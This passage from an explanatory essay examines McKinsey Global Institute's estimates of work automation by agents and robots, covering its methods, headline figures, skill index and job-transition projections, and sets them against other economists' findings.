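For *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee and colleagues divided about 800 US occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using O*NET, a public database of what each occupation involves. For each activity, they judged which abilities a person needs, such as logical reasoning, reading other people's emotions or fine control of the hands, and at what level. They then assessed whether existing technology reaches that level, including technology demonstrated only in a laboratory. The technical automation potential is the share of all work hours spent on activities for which it does.

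MGI next estimates adoption, the actual use of a technology in workplaces. A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the worker, take years to fit into a company's systems, or put off customers. MGI therefore models scenarios in which employers adopt the technology early, late or at a midpoint. To get from hours to jobs, its researchers then add the new demand for labor they expect from economic growth, aging and investment. Finally, they count occupational transitions, the moves workers must make when demand for their occupation falls.

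A hypothetical example shows how the labor needed can fall by much less than the share of work that technology could do. Someone works 40 hours a week, and technology could do 57 percent of the work, or 22.8 hours. Employers automate half of that, which leaves 28.6 hours for the worker. The product gets cheaper and customers buy 20 percent more of it, so the labor needed rises to 34.3 hours, about 14 percent below the original 40. If customers bought 40 percent more, the labor needed would return to about 40 hours.

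MGI can project both more jobs and millions of disrupted careers because employment can grow in some occupations while it shrinks in others. If employers need only 86 of 100 clerks and hospitals hire 30 more nurses in the same period, total employment rises by 16, but 14 clerks still have to find another occupation.

The weakest assumption is probably that a job is the sum of its activities. If software does nine-tenths of a task and a person has to redo the work to find the mistakes, the employer may save nothing. The assumption can also lead to underestimates of automation's effect, because a company may reorganize the work so that nobody needs to do the activity that was hard to automate.

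### Three earlier projections

*What's next for remote work* (2020), which Madgavkar wrote with Susan Lund, Manyika and Smit, used the list of activities to assess which ones people could do from home. Across nine countries, the team estimated that just over 20 percent of workers could work remotely three to five days a week without being less effective, and that more than half could do little or none of their work remotely. The estimate has held up fairly well, at least in the United States, where people have worked from home on roughly a quarter of paid days since 2023, according to a regular survey by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. The comparison is indirect because the nine countries included India and China, where fewer jobs suit remote work.

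*The future of work after COVID-19* (2021), which Madgavkar co-wrote, projected that more than 100 million workers in eight countries, or one in 16, might have to change occupation by 2030. It also predicted that the pandemic would speed up automation and online shopping and leave fewer jobs in restaurants and shops. Americans did change occupation more often for a while. The prediction about restaurant jobs looks less accurate, given the shortage of hospitality workers that followed.

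*Generative AI and the future of work in America* (July 2023) raised the projected share of US work hours that employers would automate by 2030 to about 30 percent, from a little over 20 percent without generative AI. Ellingrud, Madgavkar and their co-authors estimated that 12 million Americans might need to change occupation by then. They found that women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need to change, because women hold more of the jobs in office support and customer service. No one has yet counted how many people have changed occupation because of AI. MGI's later work still ranks office support first among shrinking occupations, so the finding about women probably still holds.

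*The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) contains MGI's best-known estimate from that year, which valued the technology at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. The paper's eight authors include Chui and Yee but not Madgavkar.

### Agents, robots, and us

The figure now most often associated with Madgavkar comes from the November 2025 report, in which Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology could in theory perform activities that take up 57 percent of US work hours. Agents account for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. Yee and colleagues use both terms more broadly than usual. An "agent" is any machine that does nonphysical work, including older software without AI, and a "robot" is any machine that does physical work.

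The report appeared in late 2025, but according to its charts, the 57 percent estimate is for 2024. It is also the lower of two estimates, based on the later end of experts' views about when technology reaches each level of ability; the earlier end gives 65 percent. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so 57 percent probably understates what machines can do now.

In this account, people would still do work that depends on social and emotional skills, such as a teacher noticing a student's expression, and physical work that needs dexterity. Adoption can also lag far behind technical potential, as it has with robots. Humanoid robots with advanced safety features cost $150,000 to $500,000 each in the United States, and most ran for only two to four hours on a charge. The team thought the price would have to drop to between $20,000 and $50,000 before employers bought them in large numbers.

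The other headline figure is $2.9 trillion of economic value a year by 2030. The team used the midpoint scenario, in which employers automate about 27 percent of current work hours by 2030, and multiplied the automated hours in each occupation by the wages paid for them. The two figures imply that American employers pay just under $11 trillion a year in wages, so the $2.9 trillion is a little over a quarter of that total.

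The estimate is not a forecast of GDP. It leaves out the cost of buying and running the technology and the value of anything new that people might produce in the hours they save. If a company automates a $50,000 job and the worker finds another job just as productive, the economy gains up to $50,000 of output, less the cost of the machine. If the worker stays unemployed, the company saves a salary but the country produces no more than before. The calculation gives $50,000 in both cases. The paper also makes the estimate conditional on organizations redesigning whole workflows instead of adding AI to single tasks.

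Only about $1.4 trillion of the total comes from recent advances in generative AI. The other $1.5 trillion comes from older automation, such as traditional machine learning, that employers had not yet fully adopted. Calling the whole sum the value of AI, as the report's summary nearly does, credits generative AI with gains from these older technologies.

The evidence that redesigned workflows produce gains comes from case studies of unnamed companies. A utility that receives more than seven million support calls a year used AI agents to handle about 40 percent of them. The agents resolved more than four-fifths of those calls without a human and cut the average cost of a call by about half. The evidence from a bank that used agents to modernize its software is more limited, with early results of "up to 70 percent code accuracy". The team chose these cases from 80 it had identified, and successes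 are easier to find and more appealing to publish than failures. In a McKinsey survey cited in the report, nearly 90 percent of companies had invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent reported measurable gains.

### Measuring skills

The report introduces the Skill Change Index, which estimates what share of the work using a given skill will be done by machines by 2030. The team matched around 7,000 skills from job advertisements to activities within each occupation. This produced about 3.4 million combinations, too many to sort by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the matching and checked samples of the results.

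Suppose a worker uses writing for six hours a week to draft reports and for four hours to record interviews. If employers automate half of the drafting and 5 percent of the interview work, writing scores 32 percent on the index, because 3.2 of the ten hours are automated. The median skill scores 28 percent in the midpoint scenario and 51 percent with early adoption. Digital and information skills tend to score highest, and skills in assisting and caring for people score lowest.

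The speed of adoption changes the typical skill's score by 23 points, while in the midpoint scenario the skills a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking are only ten points apart. The order of the skills is therefore of some use to a worker choosing what to learn, but the scores are not much use.

Yee and colleagues also report that 72 percent of skills are useful both in work that machines could do and in work that they couldn't, and conclude that most human skills will endure. This result depends on the cutoff for counting a skill as shared. According to the note under the chart, a skill is shared unless more than 80 percent of its use falls in one kind of work, so a skill with 79 percent of its use in automatable work still counts. The report's description of its method gives a cutoff of 55 percent, which would limit shared skills to a much narrower range. The European edition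 uses 80 percent, so the 72 percent figure is probably based on that cutoff.

The claim that demand for AI fluency grew nearly sevenfold in two years needs similar care. The team counted everyone employed in occupations where at least 5 percent of job advertisements mentioned such a skill, and the total rose from about one million workers to seven million. If an occupation with a million workers goes from 4 percent of advertisements to 6 percent, the count rises by a million, even though 94 percent of the advertisements still don't mention the skill. Demand clearly rose fast, but the size of the increase reflects the choice of threshold as much as the change in what employers want.

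### "A new way of working"

Madgavkar argues that AI will change far more work than it eliminates. In *The next competitive edge in business* (Fortune, 2025), she and Lareina Yee called the finding that machines could do about half of work hours "striking but easily misunderstood". They wrote that the finding did not mean half of jobs would vanish, and that full adoption could take decades.

Six months later, on the panel that Burleigh covered, she gave a much shorter period, saying that "30% to 50% of a person's work hours and work activities" could change in three to five years. She also described AI fluency as "a new way of working" rather than skill with particular software.

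The two statements are compatible if changing work is different from automating it. An accountant who spends 12 hours a week writing reports might let software draft them and spend seven hours checking the drafts. All 12 hours, or 30 percent of a 40-hour week, have changed, but the software has saved only five. Work can change this way in a few years, while automating everything that technically can be automated takes decades.

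Madgavkar's range may instead have come from the Skill Change Index. She credited "a ton of research" without naming any, but her range is very close to the index's median scores for 2030, which are 28 percent with midpoint adoption and 51 percent with early adoption. Those scores measure work that machines take over. If so, "transform and change" was a gentler description of automation, and the upper end of her range was based on the assumption that employers would adopt the technology quickly.

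Her own research that month was more cautious. In *How AI reshapes work and skills in Europe*, Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) found that the technical potential for automation in ten European countries was 58 percent of work hours, almost the same as in the United States. But they assumed that European employers would automate only 15 to 25 percent of hours by 2030, worth $1.1 trillion to $1.9 trillion. They compared the midpoint with a slower scenario and gave no value for a faster one.

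Madgavkar does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or regulation. None of her four Fortune articles is about either topic, and the 2025 report only briefly advises business leaders to keep enough oversight to manage risk.

### The September 2026 estimate

Unlike the 2025 report, *Workforce in motion*, which MGI published without her name on it, translates hours into jobs. The table compares its US figures with those of the two earlier reports.

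| Report | Work hours automated | Workers who may need a new occupation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 30 percent by 2030 | 12 million by 2030 |
| November 2025 | 27 percent by 2030 | No estimate |
| September 2026 | More than half by 2035 | 11 million by 2035 |

The 2035 share of hours comes from *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035* (Estrada, 2026). The projected number of people changing occupations has fallen from about 1.5 million a year in the 2023 report to 1.1 million. Automation hasn't slowed in the model, so the drop probably comes from either more new demand for labor or more workers staying in their occupations as those occupations change.

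The projected effect on employment depends heavily on how automated hours translate into lost jobs. In the base case of Ramírez and colleagues, automation removes labor demand equivalent to 36 million jobs. That is about 23 percent of current employment, less than half the share of hours that machines take over. If demand for labor fell one for one with hours, the loss would be more than 78 million jobs, far above the 40 million or so that the team expects growth to create. The researchers say they don't assume a one-for-one loss, and give the example of the electronic spreadsheet, which eliminated clerical jobs built on manual calculation but not accountants.

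Radiology also offers some support. Yee and colleagues point out that the number of American radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while hospitals were adopting AI to read scans. But radiology is only one occupation, and its patient population is aging, so this growth doesn't show what will happen to the whole economy.

Even under the optimistic calculation, many of the moves between occupations look hard. Only about one worker in seven has what Ramírez and colleagues call a direct pathway, a growing occupation they could enter with little retraining and no pay cut. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower wages or requirements for extra credentials. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the highest-paid two-fifths.

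*McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (2026), by Catlin and Eric Kutcher, gives examples of possible job changes. An administrative assistant already does tasks that fill about 58 percent of a project manager's time, but many employers want project managers to have a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about a fifth of the skills of a home health aide, and the new job would probably not pay well either. About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. The law requires it for 38 percent of growing jobs, and for the other 47 percent it is a preference that employers could drop.

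They also estimate that 770,000 workers a year will have to move into a different broad group of occupations, 3.6 times the historical rate. Estrada describes these as all the workers who may need to change occupations, but they would total only 7.7 million over a decade. The other three million or so of the 11 million would change occupations within their current group.

### Smaller effects or larger losses

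Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, gets a far smaller number from a similar calculation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he starts with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work tasks. He assumes that employers will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on each, he estimates that productivity would rise by a total of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade.

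MGI's 27 percent also includes robots and older software. The fair comparison with Acemoglu's share is the generative AI portion, about 13 percent of hours by 2030, which is still nearly three times as large over a period half as long. MGI and Acemoglu disagree mostly about what technology can do and how soon using it becomes profitable. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of early language models and computer vision, done before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks, and they now look too low. His method still has an advantage over MGI's $2.9 trillion estimate because he counts only the savings left after paying for the machines.

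Early data from Denmark also pointed to small effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent on pay or hours. Users said the tools saved them around 3 percent of their time. These results fit MGI's warning about slow adoption better than Madgavkar's three to five years, but the data stop in 2024.

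Evidence for larger losses comes from younger workers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Yee and colleagues cite the study as an early sign that AI may follow the familiar pattern of some workers losing out before new roles appear. MGI's method can miss such losses because it counts transitions by occupation. A young graduate whom nobody hires as a programmer has not left a shrinking occupation, and so is not counted.

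Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went much further in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He gave no model that others could check. MGI, by contrast, expects growth to create new work that people will do. If AI can do most of that work too, growth in demand no longer protects workers as it does in the example of the clerks and nurses.

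*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), a theoretical paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models the extreme case in which computers can perform all valuable work. People may still have jobs in his model, but their pay can't rise above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero. MGI's researchers, by contrast, assume that machines will remain unable to do some work over the next decade, and their forecast of more jobs in 2035 depends on that assumption.
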